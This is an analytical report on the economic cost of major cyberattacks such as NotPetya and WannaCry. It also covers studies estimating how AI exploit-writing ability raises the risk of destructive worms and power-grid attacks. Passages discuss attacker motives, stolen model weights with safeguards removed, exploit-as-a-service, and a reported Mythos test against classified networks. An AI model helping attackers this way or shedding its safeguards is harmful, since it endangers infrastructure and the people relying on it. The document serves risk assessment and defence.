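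The average loss was $498 million and the median was $15 million, so a risk model that used the average would predict over thirty times as much damage as one that used the median. Leaving out the top and bottom 1 per cent of events, about three at each end, reduces the average to $338 million. Most companies in the sample are very large, because the financial press covers those. In a survey of small businesses that the Council cites, the average cost was just over $7,000.

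Share prices reflect only investors' losses from an attack. Breaches of personal data lowered share prices by only 0.56 per cent, and the Council thinks most of the harm fell on people outside the company. After thieves stole the details of 56 million payment cards from the retailer Home Depot in 2014, the company lost roughly $300 million, and the card issuers lost an estimated $440 million replacing cards and refunding fraud.

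Many losses never become public. When hackers broke into Google in 2010, 34 other large American companies had break-ins at the same time, which became public later through WikiLeaks. Because so many losses are hidden, the Council's estimate of the total cost to the US economy in 2016 is a wide range, from $57 billion to $109 billion.

A company's lost sales can also overstate the loss to society. A customer who cannot buy from one firm may buy from its rival, or come back a month later. The first firm loses revenue in both cases, but most of the business still takes place. Halstead and Righetti point out that money spent repairing machines is different, because nobody gains an offsetting benefit from having to do the work.

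### The NotPetya estimate

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in June 2017 through tax-reporting software that most companies operating in Ukraine used. The worm then spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries into the networks of multinational companies. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that estimates the cost and explains its method.

That study, *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), was written by three economists in the US Federal Reserve system. They started with the direct losses, searching company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for victims. They found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia, whose reported costs add up to $1.8 billion.

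| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped for a time, and some vaccine orders went unfilled. |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Its European business was still working by hand six weeks later. |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Its global logistics broke down. |
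| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites. |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service. |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Offices lost email for days, and sales slipped to the next quarter. |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Its systems were not fully connected, which limited the damage. |

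The companies' figures mix different kinds of loss. Mondelez spent $84 million investigating the attack and restoring its networks, which is a loss by any definition, and the rest of its figure was lost sales. Beiersdorf's figure seems to consist largely of €35 million in sales that it made one quarter late.

The indirect losses were harder to find, because companies don't report what they lost through another company's computer failure. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared the change in each group's profits with the change at firms of similar size, in the same industry and country, that had no trading link to the eight.

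The study's example is two similar American makers of medical equipment, one shipping with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. NotPetya stopped Maersk because Maersk had a Ukrainian subsidiary, a cause unrelated to how well either manufacturer makes its equipment. If the two manufacturers' profits moved together until 2017 and then diverged, the attack is the likely reason. In the actual data, the profits of the customers and their comparison firms followed similar trends before the attack.

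Afterwards, the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the median firm's profitability. The fall was confined to customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry. The researchers found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers or on the customers' customers. They estimated the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss.

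The $7.3 billion figure is much less certain than the $1.8 billion. The fall of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.6, so the data are consistent with a fall anywhere from very small to almost twice as large. In July 2020, an earlier version of the study put the customers' loss at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*). A revision a year later halved that estimate.

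The revised version describes its figure as conservative and lists the inputs, but does not show the full calculation. The figure cannot be literally 1.3 per cent of the customers' assets, because the largest quarter of the customers averaged about $136 billion in assets each, which would make the total far higher. It is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The direct and indirect losses total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or $11.3 billion in 2023 dollars. The two parts are not fully comparable, because the companies' $1.8 billion includes lost revenue while the customers' $7.3 billion is lost profit. A firm that makes fewer sales also avoids some costs, so its lost revenue is normally larger than its lost profit.

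### Biases in both directions

Halstead and Righetti explain that the $9.1 billion could be too high because the comparison firms may have gained from the attack by winning orders that the affected firms could not fill. Suppose an affected firm loses $10 million in profit and its only rival gains $4 million. The method would measure the $14 million gap between them, but the two firms together have lost only $6 million.

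Some business clearly did move to other suppliers. Within six months of the attack, customers of the eight companies had formed 13 to 15 per cent more relationships with alternative suppliers than the comparison firms had. In 2018 they were also more likely to drop the affected companies as suppliers. Those companies lost trade for longer than their computers were down, but other suppliers probably gained much of it.

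The total could also be too low, since it leaves out governments, hospitals, private companies and every firm in Ukraine, where about 75 per cent of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti made a rough adjustment for Ukraine, allowing for its lower incomes, and got a worldwide total of about $17 billion. They do not know how far the two biases cancel out, and estimate that the damage was of the order of $10 billion.

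Even an accurate dollar total would understate the harm to Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said that about 10 per cent of the country's computers failed in one day and that half of those were beyond repair. Income per person was 10 to 20 times lower than in other affected countries, so the same hardship adds much less to the total. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that most of the loss of welfare was in Ukraine, even if most of the financial losses were elsewhere.

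### A lower estimate from a minister's claim

Halstead and Righetti also estimated the cost of NotPetya a second way. Ukraine's finance minister said the attack had cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, or about $560 million. With roughly 500,000 infections in Ukraine, that is about $1,100 per infection. They assumed the cost of an infection rises in proportion to a country's GDP per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, for example, so they took each German infection to cost 17 times as much. Adding up the costs for all the affected countries gives about $2.6 billion.

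They trust this figure less than their preferred one, which is about four times as large. Nobody can verify the minister's claim, and in the same article the head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures as "rather arbitrary calculations". The number of infections comes from one anonymous expert, who based it on clean-up work he had seen at several large Ukrainian organisations.

The $2.6 billion estimate is also too low, unless eight companies greatly exaggerated their losses. Subtracting Ukraine's $560 million leaves about $2 billion for the rest of the world, and those eight companies reported $1.8 billion. Only about $200 million remains for every other victim outside Ukraine and for the customers of all the affected companies.

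The press most often quotes a figure of $10 billion, which comes from Tom Bossert, the US president's homeland security adviser at the time. This is close to the academic study's estimate, but Halstead and Righetti could not find a public calculation for it, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

### Working out WannaCry from NotPetya

No systematic study of WannaCry's total cost seems to exist. Halstead and Righetti therefore borrowed the cost per infection from NotPetya.

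| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| NotPetya damage | About $10 billion |
| NotPetya infections | 664,000 |
| Cost per NotPetya infection | About $17,000 |
| WannaCry infections | 230,000 |
| WannaCry damage, upper bound | About $4 billion |

The $17,000 in the table is slightly inconsistent with the rounded figure of $10 billion, which gives about $15,000 when divided by 664,000. The $17,000 matches the unrounded $11.3 billion instead.

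They call the result an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine than NotPetya, which made the whole disk inaccessible. WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, which victims could sometimes recover.

But WannaCry could have cost more than this bound. The study behind the $10 billion leaves out losses in Ukraine, while the 664,000 infections include Ukraine's 500,000, so the cost per infection outside Ukraine is understated. If WannaCry's victims were mostly in richer countries, each infection could have cost more than $17,000 even though the worm was less destructive. The count of 230,000 infections also covers only the first hours of the attack, before a researcher found a way to stop most of the damage, and some machines were infected later.

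Another estimate starts from England's National Health Service, one of the best-known victims. One academic study put the cost to its hospitals and specialist clinics at about £6 million, while the UK health department estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Halstead and Righetti scaled up the lower figure, first to the whole health service and then to the world, and got about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in the assumptions this required.

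Halstead and Righetti's final range for the cost of WannaCry is $1 billion to $4 billion. Press reports have given figures of $4 billion and $8 billion and attributed both to the same insurance analytics company, Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the original calculation for either.

Despite this uncertainty, the two worms may have been the most expensive cyberattacks up to that time. A 2020 US government review of other large attacks found that the most expensive was the hack of the Office of Personnel Management, at $760 million.

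### Why the older totals are unreliable

Some lists of the worst cyberattacks put worms from the early 2000s far above NotPetya, with SoBig at $65 billion and MyDoom at $67 billion. SoBig spread by email in August 2003, and a US House subcommittee held a hearing on computer viruses that November. The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), contains three very different figures for the damage. Fred Upton, the chairman, said one version of the worm had cost over $500 million, but added that some estimates were in the billions. Gene Green said at least $3 billion, and Paul Gillmor gave a figure of almost $30 billion worldwide in his written statement.

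None of the three explained how the number was calculated. Richard Pethia, who ran a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the same figure as Upton in his written evidence, *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, and attributes it to *Business Week* and other media reports. The figure covers lost productivity, wasted hours, lost sales and extra bandwidth, and the first two sound like the same loss counted twice.

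Other statements at the hearing conflict just as badly. Anna Eshoo put the cost of all that summer's worm attacks at nearly $2 billion, a fifteenth of Gillmor's figure for SoBig alone. Gillmor wrote that viruses did nearly $50 million of damage in the United States in 2002, while Edward Markey cited an estimate that American companies spent over $12 billion that year fighting viruses and cleaning up after them.

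Tom Johansmeyer collected figures like these into a dataset of 21 large attacks since 1998, and acknowledged that many came from popular media sites and corporate blogs, with "virtually non-existent" information about methods. Many estimates had been copied from one site to another, which made them look better supported than they were. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer took the higher figure to show that cyber risk was lower than many people claimed, even with high loss estimates. The dataset is therefore unsuitable as a best estimate of losses.

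Halstead and Righetti traced many of the largest early totals to mi2g, a security firm that used a private model outsiders could not check. Critics argued that the firm had a financial interest in large numbers because they attracted media attention and customers.

mi2g's figures imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of hundreds of American organisations, run with the FBI, found that losses grew only 1.6-fold over the same period. If mi2g's 1999 figure is right and damage then grew at the survey's rate, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, compared with the $120 billion that mi2g's data imply. The survey is also imperfect, since its respondents measured costs in different ways, but its errors would have to be very large to explain a thirtyfold difference.

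Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the totals from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. A forecast about AI based on those totals would put the cost of a return of frequent worms far higher than the better evidence suggests.

### What recent attacks cost

More recent incidents have better records, though the amounts still need interpreting. Ransoms are the easiest figures to find but among the least informative about total harm. *Who Pays?*, a commentary by Surnow for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021. The ransom was only a small part of the harm, because the company runs the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States and its operations stopped for several days.

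Equifax, a credit-rating company, announced in September 2017 that hackers had obtained the records of over 140 million people. Surnow lists $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in security improvements ordered by a court. Only part of these costs to Equifax was damage to society. The settlements partly compensate people for harm from the breach, so adding them to an estimate of that harm would count it twice. The security improvements should also bring some benefit.

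In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The figure is unusually clear because the loss is the amount taken. But theft transfers wealth rather than destroying it, so a strict estimate of the world's economic loss would exclude most of the money. A government worried about what North Korea will do with the money would reasonably object to excluding it.

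The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which began in late August 2025, is the closest recent parallel to NotPetya because most of the damage came from stopping work. The company's UK factories made no cars for five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and found that it had harmed more than 5,000 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*.

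The Centre builds its totals from six kinds of cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists four of them: business interruption, the immediate response, rebuilding computer systems, and supply chain disruption. Wells (2025) gives a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and notes that the cost could be higher if the attack affected operational technology, the systems that control machinery. The Centre published the estimate in October, about three months before the recovery was expected to end, so part of it was a forecast.

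Jaguar Land Rover bore over half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. In the NotPetya study, the companies attacked bore only about a fifth. NotPetya's measurable indirect losses fell on customers, while the indirect losses from the Jaguar Land Rover attack spread through the car industry's suppliers. A company that makes parts for one carmaker cannot easily sell them to anyone else.

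Some suppliers were also waiting for money they had already earned. In late September, Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) said the company had restored more of its invoicing capacity and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. A late payment can bankrupt a small firm that has to pay wages before the money arrives.

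## What an AI-assisted worm or power-grid attack could cost

In July 2026, GovAI published two studies of how AI might change the risk of an attack at least as large as NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti studied worms and concluded that most attackers can't cause damage on that scale because they lack one narrow skill, writing elite exploits. Matthew van der Merwe studied the US power grid and found no single skill that limits attackers in the same way. The two results imply different priorities for testing AI models.

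### How the worm estimate works

Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of machines. For each of the five attacker tiers they estimate two probabilities. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the tier could launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the tier would do it if able. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the tier's yearly chance of an attack, and the tiers combine like this:

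**expected loss from the first worm = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage**

Each term (1 − p) is the chance that a tier does not attack, so their product is the chance that no tier does. Adding the five probabilities instead would double-count years in which two tiers attack.

The calculation covers only the first major worm because that worm would change the odds of another. Companies might improve their security in response, or other attackers might imitate it.

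Halstead and Righetti calculate the marginal damage from AI by subtracting the loss in a world where AI stops improving from the loss in a world that meets a condition they call Elite Exploit Uplift. The condition is met if a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to leading AI models enables 25 per cent of individual professional hackers (TA2) to find flaws and write elite exploits for them in three months of full-time work. By default, they assume that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

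They made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 forecasters replied to the first wave, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 forecasters replied to the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Both waves came before Mythos Preview.

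The samples are very small, and the experts were people the researchers could easily reach. Some of them had also commented on drafts of the study. The estimates by tier below come from the second wave, so each expert median is based on four people's answers.

### Who would release a worm

| Chance that at least one attacker in the tier would be willing | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
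|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2, individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3, teams of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4, such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5, leading states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

All three groups expect that some lone hacker would release a worm if able. There are so many lone hackers that it would be surprising if none wanted to, and from 1998 to 2005 people at this level released four to nine worms intended to cause destruction.

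The estimates for TA3 range from 4 to 90 per cent. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminal groups want money, and that spreading a worm too far attracts the police. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines from 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn so much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, but it arrested the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after a diplomatic incident with the United States. But TA3 also includes terrorist organisations, which might not care about the consequences, and only one group in the tier has to be willing.

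North Korea has already released a destructive worm, WannaCry, but the payment addresses linked to it received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in the code. A targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million. Halstead and Righetti think the difference may make North Korea less likely to try another worm.

For the leading states, they start from one case in 26 years, NotPetya, which implies a rate of about 4 per cent a year. NotPetya also damaged companies in Russia, and Russia has not released a similar worm since. The experts' 35 per cent is hard to reconcile with this record, because at that rate states that had been capable throughout would have released about nine such worms in those 26 years.

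### Who could make one

The survey asked separately about developing elite exploits and about the rest of the work needed for a destructive worm. Each cell in this table gives the chance of successfully developing the exploits, followed by the chance of succeeding at the rest of the work.

| Attacker tier | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
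| TA2 | 0.1% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 7% |
| TA3 | 6% / 33% | 1% / 5% | 25% / 50% |
| TA4 | 33% / 100% | 27% / 55% | 70% / 95% |
| TA5 | 95% / 100% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% |

The three groups agree that the exploits are the harder part, and public evidence about real attacks supports this. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model search Google's database of zero-day exploits that attackers had used. The model identified about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Their developers were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies and one prize-winning security researcher. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis. The true number is probably higher because some exploits stay secret for years.

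The estimates in the three columns are not independent. The survey respondents had read a 16-page version of the study before answering. Halstead and Righetti then adjusted their own exploit estimates for TA3 and TA4 to roughly match the survey, because the other evidence was ambiguous.

Multiplying each group's median estimates for exploits, other work and willingness roughly shows where that group sees the danger before AI improves further. This is cruder than the study's calculation, which samples repeatedly from the full range of each estimate.

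| Yearly chance of an attack implied by the medians | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 and TA2 | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| TA3 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| TA4 | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| TA5 | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts think most of the danger comes from leading states, while the forecasters think it comes from criminal groups and states such as North Korea. The right response depends on who is correct, since it may be easier to keep an AI model away from a criminal group than from a government.

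Two worms since 2009 have each cost at least $1 billion, a historical rate of about 13 per cent a year. Both used leaked exploits, but the risk model counts only attackers who can develop their own. It therefore leaves out attackers who rely on leaks, as North Korea did for WannaCry. Another leak could lead to a major worm without any help from AI.

Elite Exploit Uplift would make the most difference for TA2, whose members are willing but currently lack the exploits. They would still have to do the other work, and the experts' median estimate of their chance of succeeding at it is zero. Taken literally, this means that exploits alone would not enable them to release a worm. But Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI model good at writing exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both may depend on general programming ability.

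The size of the effect also depends on the risk model's assumption that everyone in a tier is equally able. An 8 per cent capability for TA2 therefore means an 8 per cent chance that the whole tier can do the work. If members' ability varies, it could instead mean that 800 to 8,000 of the tier's 10,000 to 100,000 members can already do it. An attack would require only one of them to have an exploit and want to use it, so the assumption may understate the danger from lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

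### What a worm could cost at worst

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves rather than asking the survey respondents. They first scaled up the losses from WannaCry and NotPetya to worst-case versions of those attacks. Two of their three calculations gave hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which they consider too high.

They put more weight on scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019 for a fictional worldwide ransomware attack.

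| Lloyd's scenario | Share of the world's computers infected | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 1.5% | $59bn | $26bn | $85bn |
| Middle | 3% | $110bn | $49bn | $159bn |
| Most severe | 3.6% | $133bn | $60bn | $193bn |

In the mildest scenario, lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion, cleaning up machines for $8 billion and ransoms for only $1 billion. The cost per infected machine is about $2,800, a sixth of the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti derived for NotPetya. The scenario also has far fewer infected machines than their scaled-up version of WannaCry.

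They conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. This is an order-of-magnitude judgement, and two of the three Lloyd's scenarios are well above that figure. The mildest scenario is the closest match for WannaCry, because the others assume more of the world's computers are vulnerable.

The Lloyd's figures also have weaknesses. Lloyd's put indirect losses at less than half of direct losses and did not fully explain how it calculated them. Crosignani and colleagues found that in the NotPetya attack, customers lost four times as much as the companies attacked. If that ratio were typical, the Lloyd's totals would be much too low. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40 per cent of a company's computers, although the 2017 worms infected far more at some companies.

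Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft reported that WannaCry compromised no known users of Windows 10, and modern security software can recognise a worm by its unusual activity. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the 2017 worst cases as near the top of what is feasible today. Their study uses inconsistent damage ranges, with $1 billion to $150 billion in the risk model and $10 billion to $100 billion in another calculation.

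### How much AI adds

With Elite Exploit Uplift, the expected loss from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Each of the three groups' 90 per cent confidence intervals spans a factor of ten to a hundred, although their medians usually lie within a factor of ten of one another.

In the survey's first wave, respondents also assessed the overall risk without breaking it into parts. Their answers are a useful check because a risk model can leave out something important.

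| Median answer for 2026 | AI stops improving | Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, forecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Total expected loss from worms, experts | $15bn | $67bn |
| Total expected loss from worms, forecasters | $10bn | $33bn |

Both groups' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triple with better AI. Even without better AI, the experts' answers imply an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year from the first such worm, and the forecasters' answers imply $990 million. Both figures are broadly consistent with the historical average of about $1 billion.

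The totals in the last two rows are much less believable. Halstead and Righetti find it implausible that the total would be $10 billion to $15 billion in a world without better AI, because that is about ten times the historical average. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest worms should cause most of the damage.

The survey's method may explain the problem. Respondents gave a probability for each range of losses, and the researchers calculated the expected loss from these. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1 per cent chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion adds as much to the expected loss as the entire historical record since 2009. Few people can reliably distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, so the totals depend heavily on guesses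 about extreme events.

The two- to fivefold increase is probably more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates both columns by the same proportion does not affect the ratio. But the increase applies to an unrestricted open model, and the risk model does not include any benefit defenders would get from AI.

A few billion dollars a year is small compared with the added losses from phishing and fraud that Anterola and colleagues estimate. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead says that the base rate of cyberattack damage "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". Worms matter mainly because a single worm could cause tens of billions of dollars of damage within days.

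### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Respondents in the first wave were also asked how two policies would change the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage, compared with publishing the model immediately without safeguards.

Under the safeguards policy, the company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and adds protection against attempts to trick it. The company also guards the weights well enough to stop a moderate effort by a lone hacker. Under the head-start policy, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted flaw-hunters get the unrestricted model for four months, while everyone else gets the safeguarded version. The company then publishes the model without safeguards.

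The median expert and the median forecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Many respondents worried that a skilled group would steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. The less skilled attackers whom safeguards mainly stop could then buy those exploits.

The main doubt about the head start was whether four months is long enough to find and fix so many flaws. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of users of popular software now install one within two weeks to three months. At that speed, a flaw that defenders repair in the first month would be gone from most machines before the model's release, but one they repair in the fourth month might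 not be. The Washington think tank CSIS likewise argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that, besides trusted access, defenders need to prioritise and repair flaws quickly.

Some respondents argued that publishing the model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit, because attackers could keep using it to look for new flaws.

Project Glasswing, which initially gave roughly 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos Preview, turned out much like the head-start policy. Anthropic could not have prolonged that head start by itself, because another company published the open model that ended it. The survey's safeguards policy assumes that the leading models stay proprietary, which no single company can ensure.

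### Whether AI has already met the condition

In summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029, according to the study's summary. A later chapter gives the years as 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative because AI became much better at writing exploits in early 2026.

When they finished the study, they still did not think AI had met the condition, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. They also noted that no single exploit Anthropic had described met all the criteria for an elite exploit. One gave complete remote control without any action by the victim, but far too few people used the software it worked on. These results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they did not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do.

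Halstead and Righetti thought it was hard to rule out that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro now fits that description. But the condition concerns what people can do with a model, so the model's scores are not enough to determine whether a quarter of individual professionals could now write elite exploits.

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

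Van der Merwe estimated that a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage.

The cost of a blackout depends largely on how many people lose power and for how long. A loss of $100 billion spread over 100 million people for a week is about $140 a day per person, more than half of the roughly $250 a day per person that the US economy produces. A short blackout is unlikely to cost much more than $140 a day per person, because some organisations have generators and people can postpone some of their work and shopping. To cost $100 billion, a blackout would therefore have to affect an enormous number of people, last a long time, or both.

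No known cyberattack on a grid has come close to causing that much damage. An attack in Ukraine in 2015 cut power to 225,000 people, according to UK Construction Media. Another in 2016 blacked out a fifth of Kyiv, but only for hours, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024).

GovAI estimates that the scenario would be about 10,000 times larger than any recorded grid cyberattack. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the 225,000 people who lost power in the 2015 attack were without it for six hours, that attack caused about 56,000 person-days of blackout. The scenario involves 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as many.

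Other published scenarios show how much the loss depends on scale. In the largest attack on an electricity company that Murray and colleagues modelled, about 1 million customers lose power. A study of attacks on London's electricity network, described by UK Construction Media, put the loss at up to £111 million a day. At that rate, a month without power would cost only a few per cent of $100 billion.

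A Lloyd's scenario from 2015 is far more pessimistic. In it, 93 million people in the north-eastern United States lose power and losses reach up to $1 trillion, as Insurance Journal reported. That is up to ten times the damage in van der Merwe's scenario, with almost the same number of people affected. The upper figure probably reflects a longer blackout or much greater knock-on losses. If losses did grow that quickly, a smaller or shorter blackout than van der Merwe estimated could cause $100 billion of damage.

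### Why one skill is not enough

Van der Merwe analysed two ways attackers might cause such a blackout. Attackers appeared to be limited by operational capacity rather than by any single technical step, because they would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Breaking into one electricity company is only a small part of this, and each further target is another chance to fail or to alert the defenders.

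Stuxnet, the worm with which the United States and Israel damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows that software can be a small part of the cost of such an operation. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates of $3 million to $20 million for developing the worm and its exploits. The whole operation, including spying and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion, so free exploits would have saved its planners very little. Stuxnet attacked a single kind of facility, whereas the grid scenario requires success in many places.

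AI could still reduce the need for staff, since a model that plans and carries out intrusions by itself can run in many copies. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have mostly confined known cyber operations to tactical uses. He expects AI to affect all three, but not equally.

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically to prevent it. An AI model that enabled less skilled attackers to black out 100 million people would probably create more serious dangers in other areas first. The effect of AI on leading states is unclear, because they may already be able to carry out such an attack and, outside active conflict, the risk of retaliation or escalation gives them strong reasons not to.

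He finds grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. A threshold at that level would cover AI models that are dangerous but still far from enabling the larger attack. It would also match the damage level in the worm survey, making the two risks easier to compare.

### Which capability tests are informative

If a lack of elite exploits stops most attackers from releasing a destructive worm, testing whether an AI model can write such exploits is a good early warning. Halstead and Righetti recommend that AI companies run such tests. However, expert reviewers of their study suggested that worms without elite exploits might cause comparable harm. If so, the risk could rise before a model passes the test.

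Existing tests measure Elite Exploit Uplift only indirectly. ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, uses browser flaws, and an exploit that requires the victim to visit a web page is not elite. ExploitBench and ExploitGym also test a model working alone rather than with a hacker. A direct test would give moderately skilled hackers a model for three months and count how many built an elite exploit. It would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would have to keep any working exploits secret until the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

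A high score on an exploit test is weak evidence that a model could enable a power-grid attack, because the attacker needs many things besides exploits. Cyber ranges are more relevant because they require a model to combine several skills over a long operation, but each range represents only one organisation. Even a model that completes AISI's hardest range every time has not shown that it can coordinate attacks on a hundred different organisations while defenders respond.

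A model that cannot get through one simulated industrial network is very unlikely to enable an unskilled attacker to disrupt dozens of real ones. Range tests can therefore help to rule out the grid scenario for weak models, but they cannot show that a strong model makes it possible.

Ruling out danger through testing becomes harder as models outgrow the tests. In July, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for assessing the most capable models. Secrecy could let testers use realistic targets that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders would be unable to check what the results imply about the risk.

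## What has been reported about AI models and classified networks

The best-known result of a secret test became public on 11 June 2026, when US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force.

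The public evidence supports a much weaker claim than the literal reading of the remark, in which an AI model can quickly defeat some of the world's most closely guarded networks.

### How the claim spread

Warner made the remark at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy, which PBS showed live alongside Huamani's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026). Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly places it in an Intelligence Committee hearing. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from an industry association and three research institutes. Rudd was not among them, so Warner was repeating something he had heard elsewhere.

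Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remark, which includes the words "thank God it was Anthropic". Warner argued that the next company to build such a model might be less careful, so the government should not rely on voluntary tests. He used the NSA's experience as an example and did not describe how the test was done.

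The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June. About a week later, social media users were presenting it as the NSA's confirmation of a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that "it would be a mistake to read that literally, I think", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not adding caveats.

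Joshi seems to have been giving an informed judgement rather than describing the test. But some outlets soon repeated his words as established detail, and their corrections, like the original claim, became more specific than the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* reported that the testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in simulated conditions, although Joshi had not called the tools defensive or the conditions simulated. Virtual Uncle wrote, without naming a source, that the NSA had used replicas of its networks.

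### The Associated Press report

On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The agency's report treats it as describing the same testing Warner mentioned, and KIRO 7 carries the report as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

| | Warner, citing Rudd | Unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
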